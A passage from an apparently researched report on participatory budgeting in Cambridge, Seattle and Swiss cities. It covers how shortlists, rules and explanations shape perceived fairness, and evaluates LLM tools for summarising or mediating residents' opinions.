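The guide lists removing bike lanes as ineligible because it conflicts with city policy. Protecting bike lanes with concrete barriers is eligible, and in March 2026 it won $150,000 with 3,275 votes. A decent argument for the rule is that Cambridge has an elected council to settle arguments about its streets, and a vote on a small fund is a poor way to reverse a transport policy. But residents could not vote to remove bike lanes, so anyone who looks only at the ballot will see no opposition to them.

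Delegates must give the city's Budget Office a short reason for each idea that doesn't reach the ballot. An LLM could condense a thousand of these reasons into a summary residents would read, with links to the originals. It could report how many ideas failed because of cost, how many because of city policy and how many because the delegates preferred something else. Residents could then see why ideas were dropped, which a summary of the 20 finalists wouldn't show.

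An LLM shortlister could also give a reason for every rejection, but its stated reason isn't always what produced its choice. It would also apply the bike-lane rule to every submission without a delegate present who might object. Zambrano and colleagues could not get the full lists of proposals from before shortlisting, so they tested their models on projects that had already reached the ballot. A model trained on past votes for such projects cannot learn that voters might like something the committees always remove.

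### Who decides how much money there is

Officials also decide the size of the fund and what to do when the next most popular project costs more than the money left. In March 2026, Cambridge had $1 million to give out. The eight most popular projects cost $782,000, which left $218,000, too little for the $250,000 basketball courts in ninth place. Under the greedy rule, the city would have skipped the courts and funded four cheaper projects from further down the list, including the free bikes and some indoor recreation in winter. Instead, the city spent $32,000 more than planned and funded the courts.

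This is easy to defend because more people voted for the courts, and easy to check because the city published the votes and costs. But a decision that voters never saw determined whether the money went to one project or four.

For the cycle that began in August 2026, the city cut the fund to $500,000. Based on the previous votes and costs, that would have paid for the top four projects, or the top five with another $10,000. Jennings attributed the cut to falling commercial property values, slower development and lower revenue from building permits, which could leave homeowners paying a larger share of property taxes. He said the city was looking for savings everywhere and planned to restore the fund to $1 million over the next few years if its finances allowed.

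Other evidence supports this explanation. Chen (2026), in *Cambridge Proposes FY28 Budget Priorities Amid Budget Warnings*, reports that the city needs to find $7 million to $8 million in savings for its next budget. There is also precedent for restoring the money, since the fund was also $500,000 in 2020, when City of Cambridge (2020) announced a shortened cycle because of the pandemic, and later rose as high as $2 million. So the cut doesn't look like capture. Suspecting capture would require some sign that officials were punishing voters' choices or had spared comparable programmes of their own.

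A process can also collapse without anyone taking control of it, because a funder runs short of money. In Providence, Rhode Island, a committee of residents from nine poor neighbourhoods cut 347 ideas to 20, and more than 1,300 people voted on how to spend $1 million. Ocean State Media's *Providence residents ran a $1M budget. Then the system fell apart* reports that the organisers then presented their work to enthusiastic city councillors. The next day, the non-profit that employed them, which was facing a deficit, laid them all off.

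### Seattle's $27 million

Seattle's participatory budget involved far more money and deeper disagreement than Cambridge's. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, two Seattle coalitions, King County Equity Now and Decriminalize Seattle, demanded that the city cut its police budget by at least half. They wanted the money to go to Black communities and community-led safety programmes.

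The council cut the police budget by 18% that November and put $30 million into participatory budgeting. According to *Seattle Cut Its Police Budget* (Kaur, 2021), only $12 million of this came directly from the police. The other $18 million came from a fund that Mayor Jenny Durkan had set up using new taxes and cuts to several departments. She had originally promised $100 million for Black residents, but the city later widened this to all communities affected by systemic racism, a change that caused trouble four years later.

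The people who had demanded the money also did most to set the agenda. The council paid $3 million for the Black Brilliance Research Project, which King County Equity Now led at first. More than 100 researchers surveyed and interviewed residents, mainly in communities of color. KUOW's *Black researchers say Seattle Mayor's Office has undermined their work* lists the five areas they recommended for spending: housing and community spaces, young people, mental health, crisis services and the local economy. The 2023 ballot still used most of these headings. One could call this capture by an organised group. The organisers argued that the people closest to a problem are closest to its solution. Without their protests, the fund would not have existed.

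### Three years to a vote

Progress then nearly stopped. The council had locked the $30 million until it and the mayor agreed on a process, according to Cascade PBS (2021). The groups behind the research fell out in its final days, and the state auditor raised concerns about the contract, which the city had awarded without competing bids.

Kiefer (2021), in *Participatory Budgeting “Clearly Delayed Until Next Year,” Councilmember Confirms*, compares the costs of two plans under consideration by the spring of 2021. The researchers wanted an outside contractor to hire a steering committee of 26 people from marginalised groups, each paid about $112,000 a year including benefits. Running this process would have cost close to $8 million, with another $6 million in reserve, leaving about $16 million for projects. The mayor's office outlined a version under the city's Department of Neighborhoods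 that would have cost $2.6 million and started sooner. But residents who had answered the researchers' questionnaires specifically didn't want that department in charge.

Part of this was an ordinary argument over cost, and part was about how much money it was worth giving up for a process that Black residents would trust. A more accurate estimate wouldn't have settled the second question. Tammy Morales, the councillor responsible, rejected the first plan as unworkable and the second because it ignored what Black residents had said. The council eventually gave the city's Office for Civil Rights the job of finding an outside organisation. In 2022 the office chose the only applicant, as it acknowledged in *Participatory Budgeting Moves Forward in City of Seattle* (2022).

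The vote finally took place in October and November 2023. Beekman (2023), in *Seattle participatory budgeting allots $27M to public restrooms, other needs*, reports that residents had submitted almost 500 ideas, which delegates and staff turned into 18 proposals. About 4,300 people voted, and six proposals won. The $27 million comes to more than $6,000 per voter, several times the figure in Toulouse.

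### What the council did with the result

A year later, the council rewrote the list. By then it had several new members, and the city had a deficit of about $250 million. The table compares what voters chose with what the council funded, using amounts from Beekman and from the Seattle Office for Civil Rights' *Seattle’s 2025-2026 Budget Authorizes $27.25 Million to Implement Participatory Budgeting Projects*.

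| Project | Vote, 2023 | Budget, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Native youth and community centre | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Public restrooms | $7.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Urban farming and food | $7 million | $4 million |
| Non-police crisis responders | $2 million | $2 million |
| Housing navigation and assistance | $2 million | not on the list |
| Housing support for young people | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
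| Arts and cultural preservation | not a winner | $4.69 million |
| Help for homeowners at risk of displacement | not a winner | $3 million |
| Day centre for young adults | not a winner | $2 million |
| Youth violence prevention | not a winner | $0.3 million |

About $10 million, or 37% of the money, moved to projects that had not won. Some of the winning projects that kept their funding also changed. Voters chose more 24-hour restrooms, but the final budget pays to make public restrooms cleaner and safer. The ballot described the housing project for young people as supportive housing or rental assistance, but the money went to repairs and improvements at youth shelters.

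Joy Hollingsworth, the councillor behind the changes, objected that the winning projects didn't directly benefit Black people. In the City of Seattle's *Councilmember Hollingsworth secures over $15 million for public safety* (2024), she thanked her colleagues for "restoring the original promise that Seattle made to the Black community". Sundberg's *Seattle Council Passes Budget Swiping Affordable Housing Funds to Boost SPD* (2024) argues that the council undermined a democratic vote.

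Both sides have a point, because the city had made two conflicting commitments. In 2020 it promised money to a particular group as a response to injustice. In 2023 it let anyone over 15 who "lives, works or plays" in Seattle vote on how to spend that money. If the promise takes priority, the council was correcting a process that had drifted from its purpose, but if the vote does, the council's changes were capture. Better data on who uses public restrooms might narrow their disagreement, but it wouldn't settle which commitment should take priority.

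The process also never settled the question that had started it, which was how much the police should get. The ballot offered alternatives to policing but no vote on police funding, and the budget that redirected the $10 million also raised police spending by 16%. A quicker process might have protected the voters' choices, since an earlier council might have respected them. One case isn't enough to establish this, because the deficit and the conflicting promises might have caused the same fight in 2022.

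Even the surviving projects have been slow. Five years after the protests, the Seattle Department of Neighborhoods' *2025 Annual Report* describes staff identifying sites and preparing for the urban farming grants. Capitol Hill Seattle's *Seattle shapes $27M in community projects including new public restrooms* (2023) reported that the money was for one round only and that the city had no plan to continue when the results came out.

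### What an AI system would have made of it

A system that read only the 2023 ballots would have found strong support for restrooms, farming and a Native youth centre, but nothing about the promise to Black residents or how much to spend on the police, because the ballots didn't cover either. A system told to shortlist projects that "benefit the community" would have had to decide which community, and could have made Hollingsworth's choice or the opposite one before anybody voted. Officials who disliked the outcome could then have changed the instruction instead of amending the budget in public.

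A system with access to all the documents could have produced the table above in seconds. That would have been useful, because the city's announcement called all nine final projects "community-selected projects", although four were not among the six winners. An LLM that summarised only the announcement would probably have repeated the phrase, but comparing it with the 2023 results could have shown residents which projects the council had added, how much money it had moved, and which of the city's two promises each side was relying on.

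## Fairness experiments: what makes people accept a budget they did not want

Seattle's participatory budget disappointed even some people whose projects won. But a city that funds exactly what voters chose still has to turn down projects that hundreds of residents wanted. If those residents think the result was unfair, they may stay away next year or press the council to overturn it.

Researchers study what makes losers accept a result by asking people to rate decisions that differ in how they were made, who won or how they were explained. The ratings measure perceived legitimacy, and the better experiments can show what raises or lowers it, but not whether a decision deserved its rating.

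### Students and two lists of winners

In March 2023, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues asked 180 students at Zurich's two main universities to divide CHF 60,000 among 24 projects, such as night buses, bird houses and a car-free street, which cost either CHF 5,000 or CHF 10,000 each (*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, 2023). The budget was fictional, but students could earn up to CHF 20 extra, depending on how much of it went to projects they had picked.

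The students voted on the same list six times, using a different ballot each time, and then ranked the ballots by how strongly they would recommend them to a city.

| Ballot | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Choose five projects and rank them | 2.31 |
| Choose five projects and divide ten points among them | 2.36 |
| Divide ten points among any projects | 3.11 |
| Choose five projects | 3.93 |
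| Divide five points among any projects | 4.38 |
| Choose any number of projects | 4.93 |

Students found the last ballot the easiest to use but recommended it least. Their recommendations depended on how well a ballot captured their preferences, and hardly at all on how easy it was to use. Everyone used the ballots in the same order, which may have affected the ratings. All six ballots produced much the same winners, except the one that let students choose any number of projects. A city that switches from asking voters to choose five projects to asking them to rank them may therefore please voters without changing much of what it funds.

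The second half of the experiment compared the greedy rule with Equal Shares, which gives every voter the same spending power. Yang and colleagues invented votes for 200 people, counted them under both rules and showed the students the two lists of winners, labelled A and B. Some students saw results from random votes, and the others saw results from a more divided city, where the imaginary voters favoured their own district and a particular type of project.

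| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Greedy rule | Equal Shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.83 | 3.44 | 0.61 |
| Fairness, before an explanation | 2.99 | 3.61 | 0.62 |
| Fairness, after an explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 | 0.96 |

These effects are large, with a first gap in fairness of about two-thirds of a standard deviation and a second of about one. It's less clear what the students were responding to before the explanation, when they had seen only the lists. With the random votes, Equal Shares funded eleven projects and the greedy rule funded nine for the same money, so some students may have preferred the longer list.

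Under the greedy rule, students tended to find the result slightly fairer when more of their chosen projects won, with a correlation of 0.21. Under Equal Shares the correlation was practically zero (0.02), meaning that students with few winning projects thought the result about as fair as students with many did. Students with few winning projects were still less satisfied with it, so people can apparently call a result fair and dislike it.

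But these students had nothing at stake, because they knew the votes were simulated and nobody would build the projects. Someone who has spent a year campaigning for a crossing outside her child's school might judge the result less generously if the crossing lost. The two correlations are also small, and with 180 students the difference between them could partly be due to chance.

### Three ways to explain the same result

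Yang and colleagues then split the students into three groups and gave each a different explanation. The first group read how the two rules work. The second saw a graph of how much money went to projects each imaginary voter supported. The third saw pie charts comparing each district's share of the money with its share of the voters, and similar charts for types of project.

The table shows how the fairness ratings changed, on a scale from −2 (extremely unfair) to 2 (extremely fair).

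| Explanation | Greedy rule, before and after | Equal Shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| How the rules work | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 1.03 |
| Money per voter | just below 0 → just above 0 | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Money per district and type of project | about 0 → −0.31 | 0.64 → 0.97 |

Equal Shares gained in every group. Describing the rule produced the biggest gain, although only 49% of the students who read the description said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule. People evidently don't need to follow a calculation closely to approve of the idea behind it.

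The greedy rule's ratings are more worrying for anyone who wants to use perceived fairness as a test. The district pie charts made the rule look less fair, while the graph of money per voter made it look slightly fairer, even though that graph showed the rule leaving more people with nothing. All of these charts were accurate, so a city could choose which to publish depending on whether it wanted to defend a greedy result or replace the rule.

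The experiment had no group that rated the lists twice without an explanation, so some of the change may have come from having more time to think. Only about 60 students saw each explanation. Students at two Swiss universities are also younger and better educated than most voters, and probably more comfortable with graphs. Older residents or people with little schooling might find Equal Shares so hard to follow that they distrust it.

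### Real money in Aarau

The Swiss city of Aarau used the Zurich results to design a real vote later that year, with CHF 50,000 to spend. Residents suggested more than 160 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of the ideas on the ballot, and the city counted the points with Equal Shares. The city's website explained the rule before the vote and afterwards showed how much each district had received.

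The city funded 17 projects, whereas the greedy rule would have funded 7. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that Equal Shares replaced the expensive projects in third and sixth place with 12 cheaper ones. He reports that the winners satisfied the preferences of 75% of voters, compared with 50% under the greedy rule. Five districts got more projects. Like the Amsterdam figures, this comparison is a recount, and residents who knew the city would use Equal Shares may have suggested more small projects than they otherwise would.

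In *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025), Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues surveyed residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who found it fairer rose by 44 percentage points. Pournaras writes that even voters whose projects lost came to prefer Equal Shares, and that people who valued altruism and compromise were more likely to change their minds. He concludes that fairer voting rules produce more legitimate results.

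This is encouraging evidence of perceived legitimacy, and it comes from people with something to lose. But only 252 people's answers could be matched across the two surveys. In the first survey they judged a hypothetical choice. By the second they had read the city's explanation, taken part in a vote and seen a long list of winners. Any of these might have changed their minds, and no similar town held the same vote under the greedy rule for comparison. People who disliked the exercise may also have ignored the second survey, which 808 people answered, compared with 3,593 for the first.

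Respondents were generally enthusiastic, but only 41% thought it fair that popular projects can be hard to fund, which is how Equal Shares makes room for smaller groups. The project in third place went unfunded while the city funded cheaper projects that had fewer points. Such cases are common. Maharjan and colleagues recounted 811 past votes and found that Equal Shares was less likely than the greedy rule to fund the four most popular projects. Many people in Aarau seem to have liked the rule overall while disliking this effect. They might stop supporting it if the project in first place lost.

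### Receipts in Winterthur

People who doubt a result may want to check it. In Winterthur, a foundation funds a committee of residents that divides grants among local cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer helped the 2025 committee use a version of Equal Shares that produced "voting receipts" showing who had paid for what.

The organisers invited 250 residents chosen by lot, of whom 42 accepted and 38 stayed to the end. Each received CHF 500 for several days of work. They agreed on eight aims for the money, such as arousing curiosity, bringing people together and keeping traditions visible. As in Porto Alegre, the participants decided how much each aim should count, here by a vote that gave curiosity 19% of the weight and tradition 6%.

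They also had to decide how to combine their personal tastes with these shared aims. Members wanted to give the aims between 20% and 80% of the money. The average was 49.5%, so the committee split the budget in half. On the decision day in March, small groups discussed how well the projects served each aim and awarded points. Every member then divided 20 points among at least three personal favourites. The calculation divided half the budget equally among the members and the other half among the aims in proportion to their weights.

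The committee gave CHF 378,901 to 43 of 121 proposals. A greedy count of only the members' personal points would have funded 35 projects, and the same count of only the groups' points would have funded 33.

A receipt lists the payments that funded each grant. One grant of CHF 14,893 went to a puppet theatre that planned to tour the neighbourhoods by bicycle. Seventeen members had given it 37 points between them, and the groups had given it 26. Neither source of support would have been enough alone, and the receipt shows how much each contributed. Anyone can check from the receipts that nobody spent more than their share and that the payments add up to the project's cost.

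Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection. But not everyone fully understood the method. The organisers presented the results in a hurry at the end of a long day. One member found the results hard to understand, another wanted a better explanation of the software, and a third said the explanations assumed too much knowledge. A fourth said some people hadn't realised that small projects need fewer points than large ones, so they had distributed their points somewhat arbitrarily.

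Opinions of the design also differed. One member felt that the weight of the shared aims left individual voices "somewhat lost". Ten of the 32 said the method had changed how they voted, not always in ways the organisers would have wanted. One stopped giving points to personal favourites, and another ignored any project that seemed to have no chance. When voters adjust a ballot in this way, it becomes a less reliable record of what they want, even if a receipt accounts for it precisely.

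The clearest example of someone who lost but was satisfied was a committee member who sits on the board of the local branch of the right-wing Swiss People's Party. This member had been "clearly in the minority" but was "quite satisfied", and had enjoyed working with younger people who disagreed. But this is only one person, who had volunteered for months of discussion. The survey covered only the committee, not the applicants behind the 78 rejected proposals, who had the most reason to complain. Receipts are also less useful to those applicants, because they record payments for the winners. Yang and Scheurer acknowledge that it was harder to explain why the method had passed over a project, and suggest that future versions show, for example, when other projects had used up the money for a particular aim.

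The evaluation has other weaknesses. Yang helped design the process, and Scheurer works for the foundation. They report that the funded projects served the eight aims better than the two greedy lists would have, with a score of 86 against 71 and 68.5. But the score is a sum across projects and averages about two points per project on all three lists, so Equal Shares scored higher mainly because it funded more projects.

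### Can a fair process make up for losing?

Political scientists have also argued about this outside participatory budgeting. *The Importance of Input and Output Legitimacy in Democratic Governance* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2019) describes one camp that thinks people value taking part in decisions for its own sake, and another that thinks most people would rather leave politics to someone else, as long as they like the results.

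Real votes are a poor way to settle the argument, because winners and losers differ in more than whether they won. A survey experiment can assign the result at random. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues, 2024) did this with 90 people at the University of Fribourg. Each person rated five municipal projects costing CHF 100,000, then read three short descriptions of how their municipality had chosen one. The descriptions varied in whether residents or the council had proposed the projects, whether there was a vote and of what kind, and whether the reader supported or opposed the winning project.

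On a scale from 0 to 10, participants across all versions gave average ratings of 6.4 for their willingness to accept the decision, 5.9 for the fairness of the process, and 5.2 for their own influence. People will evidently accept decisions they don't consider especially fair, so a city can't infer from a lack of protest that residents approve of how it decided.

Hänggli Fricker and colleagues combined this experiment with data from Zurich, Aarau and an ordinary budget vote in the small municipality of Ehrendingen. In the ordinary processes, people tended to judge their influence, the fairness of the process and the result alike, as if from one overall impression. In participatory budgeting, they judged each separately. Perceived fairness mattered in both settings, but it could not fully make up for a result people disliked.

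The contrast between ordinary and participatory budgeting is suggestive at best, since the four studies also differed in place, voting rule and type of participant. Switzerland is also an unusual setting because its citizens vote often and trust their institutions more than most people do. Losers may accept defeat more easily when they expect to win another vote soon.

Werner and Marien tested the question on a more divisive subject. In the first experiment of *Process vs. Outcome?*, people in the Netherlands watched a film about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues cite this work as evidence that citizens care a great deal about both process and result. They also cite Marien and Kern, who concluded that involving citizens is a good way to make contested decisions but doesn't fully make up for losing.

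A city can't make everyone win, so the useful comparison is between losers under one process and losers under another. Comparing winners with losers will nearly always make the result look more important than the process, because people like winning. A process that closes only a quarter of the gap between winners and losers may still be well worth having. Olken found that Indonesian villagers were more satisfied after a vote than after a meeting, even though the type of project hardly changed, which is a reason to think that some processes do help.

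### Decisions by AI

Equal Shares is an algorithm, and people in Aarau and Winterthur mostly accepted its results. They might react differently to an AI system that chose the priorities itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment on this question with 572 participants. They read that politicians, an AI system, or the two together made decisions about the EU budget.

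Participants in Starke and Lünich's experiment considered decisions by politicians the most open to citizens' participation. The researchers found no difference in how participants rated the fairness of the process and the quality of the results when politicians worked alone and when they worked with AI. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since, in either direction.

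A more recent experiment suggests that some reluctance remains even when AI only assists. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either humans or AI did tasks such as moderating. People were less willing to join the discussions that used AI and expected them to be worse. The effect was weaker among people who thought AI was good for society. If the same happened in participatory budgeting, a city that introduced an AI moderator could create a new turnout bias by putting off residents who distrust AI. But the participants were reacting to a description, and they might feel differently after a discussion that went well.

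People also seem to distinguish between uses of AI. Pournaras discusses a 2025 survey of 1,876 people in Greece, in which 73% supported using AI to detect and reduce corruption and only 2.5% named AI among the main threats to democracy. The survey had no question about whether AI should divide a budget, and people who welcome a system that checks officials' spending may still object to one that replaces the officials.

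Together, these attitudes favour using AI to assist people who keep the final say, but those people may not scrutinise its output much. In 2024, Winterthur's committee used Equal Shares for half of its budget and reviewed the 17 projects the method selected. The members made one small change to the amounts and approved the rest. They may have examined the list carefully and agreed with it, but a committee that trusted the software and wanted to finish quickly would have done the same. Residents who knew only that humans had signed off on the list couldn't tell how carefully it had been reviewed.

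### Feeling fair and being fair

The Winterthur survey shows that people can trust a method they don't fully understand. One member was relieved that the organisers had used "such a complex key", which the member believed produced a great deal of justice. Another admitted to not quite understanding the method but was glad that everything had somehow been taken into account. Yang and Scheurer reasonably conclude that a method can work even if not everyone masters the details. The trust was probably deserved here, since the committee had set the weights and anyone could check the payments. But the two members would have had the same reasons to trust a complicated method that quietly favoured the organisers' friends.

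Suppose officials remove every proposal that would inconvenience a particular developer, then hold a vote on the remaining 20. They count the ballots correctly with Equal Shares, publish clear and accurate charts, and send each voter a receipt. Voters may well rate the process as fair, but this is still capture, because the officials controlled the shortlist. The receipts cover only the vote, so to notice, a resident would need a record of rejections like the one Cambridge's delegates keep.

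Conversely, supporters of Aarau's third-placed project may feel cheated by the rule even though it gave every voter equal power and the city had announced it in advance. Their anger is a good reason to explain the decision again, and perhaps to reconsider the rule, but it doesn't prove that anyone treated them unfairly.

LLMs make this problem harder because they can write a different explanation for every resident. A cyclist could read about the new bike racks and a pensioner about the benches, and both might be happier with the same budget. If a city judged such a system by how many residents accepted the result, it would reward persuasion, and officials with the most to hide would benefit most. It would be safer to give everyone the same basic account and have outsiders check its accuracy, whatever residents thought of it.

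None of these experiments included a captured result, so they can't show whether good explanations help people detect capture or overlook it. Researchers could test this by repeating the Zurich experiment with a third list of winners, drawn from a rigged shortlist. If students who read an explanation rated that list just as fair as the other two, cities would have reason to be wary of their own satisfaction surveys.

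## Tests of AI that summarises or mediates opinions

An official can read 100 comments in an afternoon but not 10,000, and some governments already use LLMs to process the larger sets. Researchers test these systems by running them on opinions that people have written and checking whether the output covers what those people think. The tests can show which kinds of view tend to be left out, but not whether a council that reads the output makes better decisions. Most participants also came from online research platforms, and their answers wouldn't decide the questions they were discussing.

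In a made-up case small enough to check by hand, a city proposes to turn the Mill Street car park into a playground, and 100 residents comment. Seventy are in favour. Eighteen object because the car park has the only disabled bays near a clinic. The other twelve object because another district, Eastfield, has no playground, and they think it should get one first.

An LLM could summarise the comments like this:

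> Residents strongly support the Mill Street playground and look forward to a safe place for children. Some raised concerns about parking and location.

Nothing in this is false, but a councillor who read it wouldn't know that 30% of the comments were against the project, or that Eastfield came up at all. A better summary is only a little longer:

> Of 100 comments, 70 support the playground and 30 oppose it. Eighteen opponents say the car park has the only disabled bays near the clinic. The other 12 say Eastfield should get a playground first because it has none. Keeping the bays could answer the parking objection but not the one about Eastfield.

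An architect might be able to fix the parking problem, but the argument about Eastfield is a value disagreement over which district should come first.

### How a summary loses a view

A system that summarises thousands of comments usually works in steps, and the Eastfield argument could disappear at any of them.

An AI summariser may start by taking a sample of comments, since LLMs cost more to run on longer texts. A random sample of 10 of the Mill Street comments would contain nobody arguing for Eastfield about 26% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 6% of the time. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes classifying the comments first and then sampling from each category. It reports that the resulting summaries reflect the range of opinions more accurately and overemphasise the majority less. But this method can still miss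 differences within a category. If the categories are just "for" and "against", a sample of 10 will have seven supporters and three opponents, and there is a one in five chance that all three opponents wrote about parking.

Comments can also drop out before any sampling. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations, but only about 71% were usable after processing by their software. Some records were inaccessible, and the software couldn't read some of the PDF files. A resident's scanned letter could easily be lost in the same way.

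The next step is to group the comments. Many systems turn each comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group comments whose numbers are similar. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Other systems ask an LLM to label each comment. Either method might put all 30 opponents in one group. It might also put the Eastfield comments with the supporters' comments, because both are about how much children need playgrounds.

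An LLM then names each group, and the name can determine whether anyone notices the argument. "Location" and "fairness to Eastfield" could both describe the same twelve comments. Finally, the LLM drafts the summary. If the summary has to fit on one page, the LLM may give most of the space to the largest groups and replace the numbers with words like "some".

### Four models, four sets of themes

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested grouping and naming on 1,260 comments about a US rule on what shops must stock to accept food stamps. The study used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. All four models told support from opposition well, with average accuracies of 93% to 96% on 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves.

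When the models could choose their own themes, however, Mistral produced 137 on average and GPT-5.4 produced 237. The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same comments. The table shows how often the four models agreed on a comment.

| Result for a comment | Models choose the themes | Experts' 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four give the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
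| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagree about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% probably overstates the disagreement. A convenience-store worker wrote that the rule would leave shops with spoiled food. GPT-5.4 called this "small store burden", Llama and Mistral called it "small business impact", and Gemini called it "inventory waste". The first two labels mean nearly the same thing. Najera and colleagues merged similar labels before counting, but the result still depends on how similar two labels must be to be merged. Gemini's label differs in an important way, because an official would learn what worried the worker only from the word "waste".

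The fixed list made the models agree more often, but they still chose the correct category only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that such a list hides differences of interpretation without settling them. If a city's list had a category for location but none for fairness between districts, every model might file the Eastfield comments under location, and an official checking for agreement between models would see no problem.

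One suggestion is to run several models and have people read the comments on which the models differ. In a small trial with 40 comments, one human reader changed 21 labels after seeing the models' output, nine of them to labels that no model had given at first. One reader isn't much evidence, but the suggestion takes little effort to follow. It is also a better use of city staff's time than rereading 70 comments in favour of a playground.

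### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested the finished summaries. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions, written by 300 Americans for each of ten questions. Five questions asked people to take a side, for example on whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and five were open, for example on how to change tipping.

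Five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each person wrote an opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

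The models had not summarised the raters' own opinions, so a rater with an unusual view might give a low rating to a faithful summary.

The researchers also wanted to compare 18 models on many different sets of opinions, which would have required far more human ratings than they could collect. So they trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score each model's summaries against the opinions the model had been given, which avoids the problem with the raters.

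All the results for the 18 models depend on this scoring model, whose scores match people's ratings only moderately well. On ratings it hadn't seen, the correlation was about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose LLM tested. On two new topics, phones in schools and flexible working, the scoring model's correlation fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on what it was rating. A city that used DeliberationJudge to check a summary about Mill Street would therefore learn very little.

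On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.01 of the top. Averaging many scores removes random error but not a consistent bias in the scoring model, such as one towards longer summaries, so these small differences are a poor reason to choose one model over another. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then levelled off.

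### How large is the shortfall for minority views?

The study defined minority views in two ways. First, it collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked respondents whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Second, it used embeddings to find the most unusual opinions among people who took the same side or wrote about the same topic. It also picked opinions at random as a check.

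The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored on representation. The last column gives the gap in points on the human raters' five-point scale, where one point equals 0.125.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Gap (0 to 1) | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Writer felt in the minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| Writer felt in the minority, AI | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |
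| Unusual opinions, all ten questions | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Random opinions, all ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

For unusual opinions, all 18 models had a gap of between 0.031 and 0.040, so switching models wouldn't help much. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. An average loss of 0.3 points could mean that every unusual opinion comes across slightly less well, or that nine out of ten lose nothing and the tenth loses three points, which would be much worse for the person who wrote it.

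The two groups picked out by these definitions also overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in a minority held common opinions, such as being unsure about tariffs. Some people with the most unusual opinions, including one who thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, didn't think of themselves as a minority. Neither definition measures how well a summary covers the smaller side of an argument, like the 30 opponents in Mill Street. The search for unusual opinions comes closest to the case of the twelve who mentioned Eastfield, since it looks for rare reasons among people on the same side.

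The order of the comments doesn't seem to matter. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but the test in its appendix found none. The researchers gave GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B up to 1,000 comments on each of two topics, and comments near the beginning, middle and end of the list did about equally well. The test covered only these two models, so a city using another one could run the summary twice with the comments in different orders.

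Better instructions might reduce the shortfall. The models in DeliberationBank were told only to write an overall summary and to use percentages for any statistics. They were not asked to cover minority reasons. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that having a model first work out how common each view is can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but works less reliably in smaller ones. Newer models may also do better, since the 18 tested date from 2025 or earlier.

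### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator drafts something people might agree on, whereas a summary reports what they already think. Most current work on AI mediators builds on the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

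Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion. One LLM used these paragraphs to draft many candidate statements for the whole group. A second LLM used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and kept the winning statement. It repeated this process several times, and the participants then ranked the resulting statements themselves.

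Each participant then wrote a critique of the winning statement. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group voted again. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question. For Mill Street, the first winning statement might support the playground without conditions. A driver with a disability could object, and the revised statement might support it only if the disabled bays stay.

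Both LLMs were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, with extra training on people's ratings and rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements, so asking a chatbot for a compromise without that step may not produce the same results.

### Was it better than a human mediator?

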